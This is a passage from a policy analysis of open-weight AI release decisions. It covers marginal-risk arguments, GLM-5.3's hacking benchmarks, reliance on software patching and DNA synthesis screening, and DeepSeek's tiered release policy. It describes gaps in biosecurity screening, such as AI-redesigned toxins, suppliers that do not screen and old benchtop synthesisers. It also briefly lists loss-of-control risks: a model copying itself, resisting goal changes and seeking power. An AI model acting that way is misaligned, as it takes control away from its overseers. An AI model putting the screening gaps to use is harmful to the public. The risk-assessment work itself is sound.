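Fake sexual images show why comparing peak ability can mislead. People skilled with Photoshop had long been able to make them, and an expert's picture might have been better than a model's. But open image models let far more people make them, including people without that skill. Someone could also fine-tune a model on one particular person and share it, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that many of these models could run on a phone or a laptop.

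Inkling-Small raises the same issue, because it put ability similar to Inkling's within reach of many more people, yet a comparison of peak scores would show almost no change. At full precision, Inkling needs about 2 terabytes of chip memory, or sixteen of Nvidia's H200 chips. A compressed version of Inkling-Small needs 180 gigabytes, which two H200s can supply. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) lists a ready-made setup at $22 an hour. On a test of fixing real software bugs, Inkling-Small scored 80.2 per cent and Inkling 77.6, according to Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026).

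In this case the step was probably small. DeepSeek's V4 Flash is about the same size as Inkling-Small, and the card lists both at 40 on a general index of ability. Thinking Machines could have used that comparison to support its claim that neither of its models meaningfully broadened access to dangerous skills. Instead, it wrote that models of comparable or greater strength were already available to download, which leaves out the cost of running them.

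### Replies to the objection

The marginal-risk argument is strongest when applied to a single release. If an attacker can already download another model that is as good at the same dangerous task, and as cheap and easy to use, withholding Inkling does not hinder the attacker and deprives researchers and businesses of a tool. In that case, the developer is right that its own decision makes little difference to the risk.

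Some people also doubt that the drift would go unnoticed. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and that governments will react to the first serious incidents. This is plausible for hacking, where attacks are frequent. The essay concedes that the argument may fail for biological terrorism, which is so rare that nobody might attempt an attack between the small increase and the large one. A late ban would also leave every published model in circulation, so the warning has to come while the risk from models already public is still tolerable.

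A fixed limit stops the drift. In the example, a limit of 55 permits five releases and blocks the sixth, whatever other developers have published. Raman and colleagues recommend absolute thresholds with a safety margin, and suggest that the limit for an open-weight model might be halfway to the level of a human expert. That limit is strict, because even as released, gpt-oss scored more than half the expert baseline on TroubleshootingBench.

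A running total works similarly. Evaluators choose a starting date and add up all the increases since then. An allowance of 10 points would permit three 3-point increases but not a fourth. The total could also include changes that a test score misses, such as cheaper hardware, and evaluators could subtract points when defences improve. Subtracting points would fit the *International AI Safety Report*'s point that better defences can keep marginal risk low as models advance. But somebody has to keep the total, and no developer is well placed to do that for its rivals.

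The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, combines the two approaches. Under it, developers would suspend any release that crosses a fixed red line and periodically review whether cumulative trends have changed the right threshold. But it also recommends lighter testing for models well below the level of the best closed models. As the best closed models improve, a model with the same dangerous skills would qualify for less testing each year, which brings back some of the drift that the red lines are meant to stop.

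Fixed limits are hardest to defend after one developer has ignored them. If the limit is 55 and somebody publishes a model that scores 65, a second developer with a model at 64 can fairly say that withholding it would achieve little, but not that it is safe. An honest developer would report separately that the release adds little risk and that the total risk is above the limit. The second finding gives governments and defenders a reason to act, even if it does not change the developer's decision.

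Rules that bind every developer would make that situation less common. In July 2026 Anthropic called for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and acknowledged that the tests would have to be global to work. Anthropic develops closed models, so it has a commercial interest in how governments treat open ones, but the proposal would apply to its own models too.

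### Widening access in stages

Thinking Machines expects its argument to weaken as its models approach the frontier, where no comparable model will already be available. For those models, it proposes widening access in stages, moving to the next stage only when the evidence supports it. A release could begin with a limited group using the model on the company's servers, then open to the public under monitoring, and eventually reach open weights. Between hosted use and open weights, the company would offer fine-tuning through Tinker, its online service for adapting a model without receiving the weights. With Tinker, the company could still monitor use, keep its guardrails running and close an account.

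The stages would let defenders with early access find and patch weaknesses, as Anthropic let a small group of organisations do with Claude Mythos Preview. Vetted defenders could fine-tune the model into protective tools, and vetted safety researchers could study its internals. Monitored public use would show how people try to misuse the model while the company can still respond. The company need not publish the model at the end, but a model it holds back today might become safe enough to publish once defences improve.

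Inkling itself went through little of this. The outside testers had early access, but the weights became public the same day Tinker began offering the model. The company also previewed Inkling-Small that day but held back its weights for two weeks to finish testing.

The main advantage of staged access over immediate publication is that the developer can still stop. It is less reliable as a way to learn about misuse. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a developer who offers fine-tuning as a trial for open release will usually not want to restrict the training data, because the aim is to see realistic misuse. Guardrails make the trial safer but hide some of what people would do without them. An attacker who knows that the weights are coming can also wait for them, so a trial with little misuse is weak evidence that the model is safe to publish.

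Thinking Machines wants the stages to move quickly so that what defenders learn stays relevant as models advance, but NTIA cites an estimate that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. The company has promised a fuller framework but has not yet said what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, what would halt the process, or how to measure whether the ecosystem is ready. Until it does, it could delay a release by two months and still not know whether the organisations it was waiting for had patched anything.

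## GLM-5.3: relying on others to patch software in time

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, waited two weeks before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, a model that is unusually good at hacking. After that, safety depended mainly on patching, which is an external defence, meaning one that someone other than the developer runs. Software maintainers had to find flaws, write fixes and get users to install them before attackers could use the model to exploit those flaws. The maintainers had some warning, because a closed model had reached a similar level of hacking skill a few months earlier.

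### From Claude Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced that closed model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's later analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), describes it as the first model able to build a sophisticated exploit from start to finish on its own. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to make someone else's computer do what the attacker wants. Anthropic expected other models to catch up and wanted defenders to have a head start, so it kept the model off the market and gave trusted defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing. These defenders have used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That April, Chmura (2026) predicted in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would increase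 over the following months.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had trained the model on hacking tasks in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and its model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain to the later stages of training, during which hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, and let only selected security partners use the model during that time. It published the weights in late August, about 20 weeks after the Mythos announcement.

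Z.ai presented the release as a challenge to restricted models such as Mythos. According to the Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen, it argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too. The company also described three protections, which were screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to reject malicious tasks. The first two are guardrails that stayed on Z.ai's servers. Only the refusal training was included in the weights, and users can remove it. The limits on who could use the model ended when Z.ai released the weights. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not then control how people modified or used GLM-5.3.

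A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said that to the best of their knowledge no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying a release of weights. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes the researcher as calling the delay a sign of more sophisticated risk management. Concordia wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Z.ai, so it is not a neutral judge. The delay was still a real precaution, since Z.ai could have stopped the release if the checks had gone badly. But the model card reports only the model's scores, not what the checks found.

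### What the tests found

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, described GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that it trailed leading American systems by about four months, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). On 29 September Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Mythos. Fasano and colleagues also judged the built-in safeguards weak and concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious actors could do.

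Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so it gains if customers or governments come to see a free rival as dangerous. Its comparison of Z.ai's safeguards with its own deserves particular caution. The finding about hacking ability is easier to trust because others reached similar conclusions. Irregular, a security research firm, reported in October that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open model. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment with somewhat different scenarios. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Irregular's report.

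The most detailed public results come from Japan's AI Safety Institute, which published its evaluation on 30 October. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the method. The institute used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model submits an exploit, and a grading tool runs it to check what it achieves. Each task is worth up to 16 points, and a model gets all 16 if it can run arbitrary code. Reaching the top level requires at least control over which instruction the program carries out next.

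| Model | Average score (out of 16) | Tasks at the top level | Tasks in the top three of five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 | 19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 | 5 |

The institute estimated that the whole GLM-5.3 run, which took about 74 hours, would cost $679 in usage fees, or about $85 for each exploit that reached the top level. CAISI reported a higher score on the same benchmark, about 9.8 points, but it gave the model three attempts at each task and kept the best.

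The institute tested V8 without the browser's sandbox, which confines an attacker who has broken into one part, so these results do not show that GLM-5.3 can take over a computer through Chrome. The flaws were also public, so the model may have seen fixes or exploits for them in training, and the test did not measure whether it could find new ones. Skill with known flaws still matters a great deal for patching, because attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was, and anyone who has not yet installed the fix is exposed.

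The institute nearly missed the danger. In its first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points, well below GLM-5.2, because it never called the grading tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. The score rose to 8.34 only after the testers changed three settings that govern how the test software handles the model's reasoning. On 2 October, a month after the weights came out, the institute had reported, based on GLM-5.2, that advanced exploit-writing had so far spread only to a limited extent among open-weight models. A defender who relied on the institute and missed CAISI's assessment of 17 September would have learned of the danger about two months after the release.

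### What an argument from external defences has to establish

A developer that relies on an external defence is making a claim about people it does not control. A car manufacturer can test its own brakes and replace a supplier whose parts fail, but Z.ai cannot order a hospital to install an update. A safety case that depends on such people should therefore cover five things:

1. **The defender.** "The security community" is too vague. The case has to say which organisations will do each part of the work, and for which systems.
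2. **The performance needed.** This might be the share of exposed machines that must have the fix, or the share of attacks that somebody must detect.
3. **The time needed.** The defence has to be in place before attackers can use the model, and it has to last as long as they can.
4. **Evidence that the defender will act.** Past performance on similar problems is better evidence than a promise, and money and staff for the work are better evidence than good intentions.
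5. **The consequence of failure.** The case has to say how much harm would follow if the defender were late, and what anyone could still do about it.

Most of these are ordinary questions about a supplier. The last is harder to answer for published weights. The developer of a hosted model can suspend it while a defender catches up, but after publication the defenders must also provide any fallback, for example by disconnecting a vulnerable system until a fix is ready.

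Some arithmetic shows how the time and performance requirements interact. Let *H* be the head start, *f* the time it takes to find a flaw and write the fix, and *h* the time in which half of the machines still waiting for the fix will install it. Some share *u* will never install it. If *f* is shorter than *H*, the share still exposed when attackers get the model is

*u* + (1 − *u*) × 2^(−(*H* − *f*)/*h*)

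Suppose, using invented figures, that the head start is five months and that finding and fixing the vulnerabilities takes three. Suppose also that 5 per cent of machines never update, and that half of the others still waiting do so each month. About 29 per cent of machines are then still exposed when the head start ends. Doubling the head start to ten months would cut this to about 6 per cent, but no delay could bring it below 5. A real developer would need separate figures for browsers, hospital equipment and factory controls. Whether 6 per cent is acceptable also depends on the attacker. A gang that attacks whatever it can reach will find fewer victims, but a government that wants to enter one power station can still do so if that station has not updated.

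### Finding, fixing and installing

Finding flaws is now the fast part of securing software. Glasswing has found 10,000, and Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400, including over 1,000 of critical or high severity. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

Someone then has to check each report and write a fix. *GLM-5.3* (noze, 2026) reports that models caused 759 program crashes in the research behind CyberGym, a benchmark on which GLM-5.3 scores well. Manual checking confirmed nine previously unknown flaws. At that rate, a maintainer would have to check about 84 crashes to find one such flaw. An attacker has to sort through the crashes too, but can stop after finding a flaw they can exploit.

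On 18 August, Z.ai's public ledger, which had been public for only four days, listed 2,436 findings, of which Z.ai had disclosed 53 and kept 2,383 under embargo. An embargo keeps the details of a flaw secret, usually while the maintainers prepare a fix, so some of the embargoed flaws may already have had one. But unless maintainers dealt with most of the backlog in about ten days, Z.ai published the weights while hundreds or thousands of the flaws it had found still had no fix. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 could then use it to search the same software and might find some of the same flaws.

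Z.ai could have tied the release to the ledger by promising to hold the weights until maintainers had fixed, say, nine in ten of the critical findings and a set share of users had installed the fixes. It said it delayed the release to test and strengthen its own controls, most of which stayed on its servers. Waiting for the fixes to be installed would probably have taken much longer than two weeks, but it would have protected people after the release.

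Installation varies most. A browser can update itself overnight on millions of computers. A hospital may have to test an update first, because a bad one could stop equipment that patients need. An old security camera may never get one, because its manufacturer has stopped supporting it or nobody remembers it is on the network. SecureWorld's *Alert* quotes an industry commentator who expects cheap open-weight hacking tools to do the most damage to equipment like this, such as cameras, door controls and heating systems. This is one person's opinion, given without figures, but it fits the formula, in which a longer head start helps least where *u* is high.

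The length of the head start also varied among defenders. Glasswing's members had about 20 weeks with Mythos before the GLM-5.3 weights came out, and Z.ai's security partners had two weeks with GLM-5.3 itself. Other defenders got no early access, though they benefited if someone with access found and fixed flaws in software they used. If open models stay about four months behind closed ones, each new closed model will give its authorised users another four-month head start. That is useful for fixing new code but is a short time for replacing a building's cameras, and nobody can guarantee that the gap will last.

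### The PHP emergency

An emergency in October 2026 offers some evidence about whether software can be patched in time. An estimated 70 per cent of websites use the programming language PHP. Security researchers found two critical flaws in it during audits with OpenAI and Google models, and the PHP project released fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that many people feared attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before they were fixed, and that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks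 remain elusive* (2026).

The fixes came out before any reported wave of attacks, which is encouraging. Some of the largest sites also had a fallback and used it. But attackers had working exploits within five days of the fixes, so a website updated once a month could easily have been patched too late. A small shop can't shut its site for a week as easily as the BBC can restrict access to parts of its own. The five quiet days do not show how many sites had installed the fixes, or what happened to the rest later.

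PHP is also close to the best case for patching. It has active maintainers, the flaws got wide press coverage, and most website owners or their hosting companies can update it remotely. A safety case for a model like GLM-5.3 that relied on a response this fast would need evidence that less famous software gets similar attention, and that defenders could keep up that pace if emergencies came every week.

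### Whether open models help defenders more

Z.ai summed up its case on the social network X: "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces." It added that such a world must have an open shield too. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can also benefit defenders. Open-weight models are often much cheaper to run than closed ones, and they let an organisation scan secret code without sending it to anyone else. A closed model's provider may also mistake a defender for an attacker and block its requests. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 during its breach because the guardrails on American frontier models had blocked its requests for help.

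Defenders could get part of this benefit without published weights. Alongside GLM-5.3, Z.ai launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code for flaws, as *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports. It also offered to scan open-source maintainers' projects. Z.ai could have run both services while keeping the weights private. OpenAI and Anthropic take a similar approach with their most capable hacking models, which organisations must register to use, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Publishing the weights mainly helps defenders whom providers reject, who cannot send their code elsewhere, or who want to adapt the model. These can include important organisations, such as Hugging Face.

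The two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of software. For a company that writes its own code and can update it within hours, finding flaws is the slow part. A cheap model that finds them faster probably helps the company more than its attackers, since the company can check each new version before anyone outside sees it. When a device cannot be updated, its owner gains almost nothing from finding flaws faster, while an attacker gains a lot. GLM-5.3 therefore probably made some systems safer and others more dangerous. A developer cannot offset the harm with the benefit in a safety case, because a hospital with old equipment that cannot be updated does not benefit from a technology company's better code.

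### Misuse after release

Attackers use open-weight models. 日本時事新聞 writes that the Japanese institute's report mentions a case in which attackers installed one in a cloud system they had taken over, but the article does not name the model. In August the security firm Dream found that open-source AI agents had been used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, but that was before the GLM-5.3 weights were public. Neither case is confirmed misuse of GLM-5.3. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that many of the AI-made exploits in real attacks were poor. That is little reassurance now, because GLM-5.3 is much better at writing exploits than the open models attackers had then.

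Misuse of GLM-5.3 may never be confirmed, even if it is common. The model card page shows about 410,000 downloads in a month, and Z.ai cannot see what people do with those copies. Investigators who find an exploit usually cannot tell which model wrote it. Defenders can count unpatched machines more easily than attackers, and Z.ai could count the machines that remain unpatched for the flaws in its own ledger.

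## DNA synthesis screening: relying on a checkpoint run by other companies

Besides patching, a developer worried about biological weapons can point to DNA synthesis screening as an external defence. Engineering a virus or toxin usually requires DNA with a particular sequence, which laboratories often buy from companies that make it to order. Many of these companies check orders before shipping them. The developer could therefore argue that even if a published model explained how to make a dangerous agent, few people who read the explanation could get the materials.

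### From written advice to a physical agent

Language models produce text and protein-design models produce sequences of letters, which someone still has to turn into a physical substance. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University says that turning an AI-generated sequence into a useful amount of working toxin is far from simple, because it takes expertise, equipment, time and money. A capable model may provide some of the expertise, but its user must get the DNA elsewhere.

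Ordering DNA is also one of the few steps an outsider can see. Nobody logs the use of a downloaded model, as The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* points out, so a DNA order might be the first visible sign of a plot. Christine Wormuth, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, describes obtaining synthetic DNA as the point where "digital ideas become physical reality". IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a strategy paper from June 2026, calls this step the highest-leverage chokepoint, because almost every route to an engineered pandemic pathogen depends on synthetic DNA or RNA.

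In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for a law that would require DNA suppliers to screen orders, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed it too. A company whose chief executive has asked for mandatory screening would struggle to argue in its own safety case that voluntary screening is adequate.

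### What a supplier checks

Screening software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that the software compares both the DNA and the protein it would produce, because different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. The supplier also checks who the customer is, whether their institution is legitimate, and whether the stated research makes sense. If the software flags an order, staff review it and may ask the customer for more information, refuse the order or report it.

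The follow-up is hard because dangerous orders are so rare. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA supplier, says in Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins. As an invented example, if one order in a million is dangerous, and the software flags 95 per cent of dangerous orders and 1 per cent of harmless ones, then out of 100 million orders it would flag 95 dangerous ones and about a million harmless ones. Only about one flag in 10,500 would be real. Any supplier with rare threats and imperfect software has this problem. Staff who have cleared thousands of false alarms may clear the real one too, unless the customer check gives them a reason to stop.

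Real attempts to order dangerous DNA are too rare to show how often suppliers stop them, so the evidence for a safety case has to come from tests.

### Who has to screen

Screening began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the American history to 2002, when the chemical synthesis of poliovirus showed that DNA synthesis could be misused. Private organisations wrote screening software in the mid-2000s, and members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have long promised to screen. In April 2024 the White House made federal funding for life sciences research conditional on buying from suppliers that screen.

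The White House replaced that framework on 5 November 2026 with the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main changes. Researchers with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the sequence) through a screener verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers had mostly attested to their own compliance. Buyers who break the new rules can lose funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

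The policy does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening, and it can undercut competitors that do. Two bills in Congress could close this gap, but neither is law. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, survey the rules elsewhere as they stood in June:

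| Where | Rule | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy, November 2026 | Buyers with federal life sciences funding, fully from October 2027 |
| United States | Bills S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Nobody yet |
| European Union | European Biotech Act, proposed December 2025 | Nobody yet; would oblige suppliers to screen and report |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance, 2024 | Nobody; suppliers follow it voluntarily |
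| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Nobody yet; would make non-compliance an offence |
| International | ISO 20688-2, a technical standard, 2024 | Only those who adopt it |

Much of the world has no screening rule. IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, found public evidence of screening at only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers. Others may screen without advertising it, and IFP describes the supply of complex genes as concentrated in a few companies, so the share of orders screened is probably well above one in ten. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules may lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening even without a treaty, because they want to keep access to the American market. This is a reasonable hope for companies that export to the United States, but suppliers with only local customers would not have this incentive.

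### What the software catches

The best-known measurement comes from a study that Microsoft researchers published in *Science* in October 2025 with colleagues from screening companies and DNA suppliers. They used open-source AI tools to design about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, then ran the matching DNA sequences through the screening software. They did not make any of the proteins.

The software caught nearly all the proteins in their original forms but missed many of the redesigned ones. One tool flagged about 23 per cent of them, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. Most of the vendors then updated their software, which raised average detection to 72 per cent. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports a final average of 97 per cent, but only for the variants that computer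 predictions rated more likely to work like the originals.

If those predictions are right, the 97 per cent figure is more relevant, since a toxin that does not work is not a threat. Nobody made the proteins, so the study did not test those predictions. A supplier generally relies on the tool it has chosen, not the average of all the tools, so a safety case should give the result for the weakest tool in use.

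In a harder test since then, described in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) gave four updated tools short pieces of the redesigned sequences. Two performed well without further changes, even on pieces of 50 nucleotides, the shortest length the new American policy covers. Of the others, one missed too many dangerous sequences and one raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better. They conclude that updated software works against the design tools in wide use today, and expect it to work less well as those tools improve. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes software that would predict what a sequence does instead of checking what it resembles, starting with toxins. Wittmann and colleagues say no such system is ready for use.

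These results cover only the screening software, and a supplier's staff still have to act on the orders it flags. Zakaria and colleagues cite a red-team study in which 36 of 38 suppliers, including 12 of the 13 consortium members tested, filled a hazardous test order. A developer who relies on screening should cite tests of the whole process from order to shipment and treat the software scores as a best case.

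Screening's operators can repair it, which is an advantage over any safeguard built into published weights. The Microsoft project took ten months to find the weakness and distribute a fix to suppliers worldwide, according to the company's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. The design tools were already public during those months, so anyone could have used them against software that had not yet been fixed. The project also depended on researchers finding the weakness before an attacker did.

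### The weakest supplier

Suppose that suppliers screen 80 per cent of all orders by volume and catch 95 per cent of the dangerous ones they screen. Screening would then stop 0.8 × 0.95 = 76 per cent of dangerous orders placed at random, but none of those placed deliberately with suppliers that don't screen.

Let *w*ᵢ be supplier *i*'s share of orders and *q*ᵢ the chance that it stops a dangerous one. If a buyer picks a supplier at random in proportion to these shares, the chance of stopping a dangerous order is the sum of *w*ᵢ*q*ᵢ. If the buyer knows the market, the chance is the smallest *q*ᵢ among the suppliers that will sell to that buyer. Suppose suppliers that screen stop 95 per cent of dangerous orders and the others stop none. Raising the share of orders screened from 80 to 99 per cent would then raise the chance of stopping the random buyer from 76 to 94 per cent, but the chance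 of stopping the informed buyer would stay at zero if any supplier that doesn't screen would sell to them. A safety case that assumes a determined attacker must therefore use the chance of being stopped at the weakest supplier the attacker can buy from.

IFP is more optimistic, estimating that screening by roughly 80 per cent of suppliers would meaningfully reduce the risk, as long as buyers cannot tell which suppliers screen. In the example, if a buyer has probability *p* of identifying a supplier that does not screen and otherwise orders at random, the chance of stopping them is (1 − *p*) × 76 per cent. This is 68 per cent if *p* is one in ten and 38 per cent if it is one in two. The formula leaves out the possibility that uncertainty may also deter people from trying.

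However, keeping *p* low conflicts with other aims. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that the American government will publish a list of approved suppliers, which honest buyers need to comply. A supplier missing from the list may still screen, so the list probably reduces doubt about who screens without removing it. Secrecy is also awkward for a model developer, whose public argument would depend on facts that protect best when few people know them.

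Reporting matters for a similar reason. A refused buyer can try again, and if each order has a 24 per cent chance of getting through, three independent attempts have a 56 per cent chance of at least one success. Reporting a refusal to the police can prevent further attempts. The new policy requires screeners to report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, which could help more than raising the detection rate by a few percentage points.

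### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the order. In November 2025, AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* described American policy as encouraging manufacturers to check who bought the machines. Under the 2026 policy, federally funded buyers may purchase only machines that block any job a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes free software that can run such checks on benchtop machines, so cost need not be an obstacle.

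DNA synthesis machines already in laboratories are a bigger problem. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, points out that the policy covers only new machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones but does not require them to. The manufacturers are in a similar position to a developer who has published weights, although machines can wear out. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write for the non-profit Sentinel Bio that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop synthesisers.

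Gronvall also warns that people can modify DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch, and screening does nothing about those. She would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help whatever the source of an outbreak.

### What a model developer could claim

A developer could fairly claim that someone who uses its model to plan work with a known pathogen or toxin runs a substantial risk of being refused or reported if they order DNA from a supplier with up-to-date screening. The developer would need to name the countries and kinds of supplier the claim covers, and list what it leaves out, including suppliers that do not screen orders, older benchtop DNA synthesisers and methods that do not use synthetic DNA. The claim would not justify reducing the estimated risk of an attack to 24 per cent of its original value, let alone to 3 per cent.

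The claim is strongest for novices, who seem most likely to order from a well-known company and be refused. Novices are also the people a capable model would help most, and it might help them get past the screening too. Monrad and colleagues say that, given what AI agents can already do, many current screening methods may be inadequate without further updates. A developer therefore should not treat the model and the screening as independent. Before release, it should test under secure conditions whether the model weakens the screening, and share any weakness with the screening companies first.

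Timing also limits the claim, because a developer who published weights in January 2027 and cited the new American policy would be relying on rules that do not take full effect until October. The developer could wait or base its case only on the screening that suppliers already do. Even after October, a later administration can revise the policy, since it is an executive one, and NIST's work on it depends on funding that Congress may not provide. A law covering every supplier would be a firmer basis, though a later Congress could repeal it.

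Such a change has already happened once. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records that on 5 May 2025, about a year after the White House issued its first framework, an executive order told agencies to revise or replace it. The replacement took 18 months. OpenAI released gpt-oss during that period, after testing the model's own capabilities. If its safety case had instead depended on the 2024 framework, the order would have removed part of its support three months before the release, when OpenAI could still have waited. If a developer had released a model in April 2025, its weights would already have been public when the order was issued.

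## DeepSeek's release policy and the EU Code of Practice: conditions set before publication

A developer can write its release rules before it has a particular model to defend. DeepSeek did this on 3 December 2026, when it published a 12-page summary of how it will decide whether to release a model's weights. The European Union had already set conditions in the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, and in a code of practice for developers of the most capable models. Both DeepSeek and the EU require a safety margin before release, which is the gap between the estimated residual risk and the level judged unacceptable.

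DeepSeek may still change the policy's text. On 4 December the Chinese news site 观察者网 noticed that the policy was no longer on the company's website, but its report, *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), gives no reason for the removal. Several journalists had described the policy by then, and their accounts agree on the main points.

### Three tiers in four areas of risk

DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Manipulation means persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or a few very influential ones. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) reports that this category includes a model copying itself, resisting changes to its goals and seeking power.

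In each area, testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards would bring the risk down to an acceptable level. The last answer depends on how people get the model, so DeepSeek approves hosted service and open weights separately. It then compares the model with the strongest open-weight models and the leading closed ones, and assigns a tier:

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Main conditions for publishing the weights |
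|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, safeguards, consideration of a staged release, committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, committee approval |

A model gets a separate tier in each area, so one that trails the frontier on general tests can still be L3 in hacking.

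DeepSeek has five red lines, which are levels of risk it will not accept, whatever other developers have released. It takes them from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Each describes the deployment setting, the source of the threat, and the ability that would make the harm possible. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek applies the red lines by expert judgement, without fixed numerical limits.

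DeepSeek's red lines are fixed, but whether it has to do a red-line analysis depends on a model's tier, which is set by comparison with existing open-weight models. A new model slightly worse at hacking than the best of them would be L1, even though the best open-weight models can already exploit most of the recent flaws in Moonshot's test. If the best open-weight model has crossed a red line, one just behind it can be released without this analysis, even if it crosses the line too.

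A model's tier can also fall while its abilities stay the same. A model that scores 82 on a test of some dangerous skill is L3 if the best closed model scores 80 and the best open one 65. It drops to L2 if DeepSeek waits until a closed laboratory releases a model that scores 90, and to L1 once a rival publishes the weights of a model that scores 84. DeepSeek could avoid this problem by analysing every candidate against the red lines as soon as any public model approaches a red line.

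### What DeepSeek records, and which safeguards last

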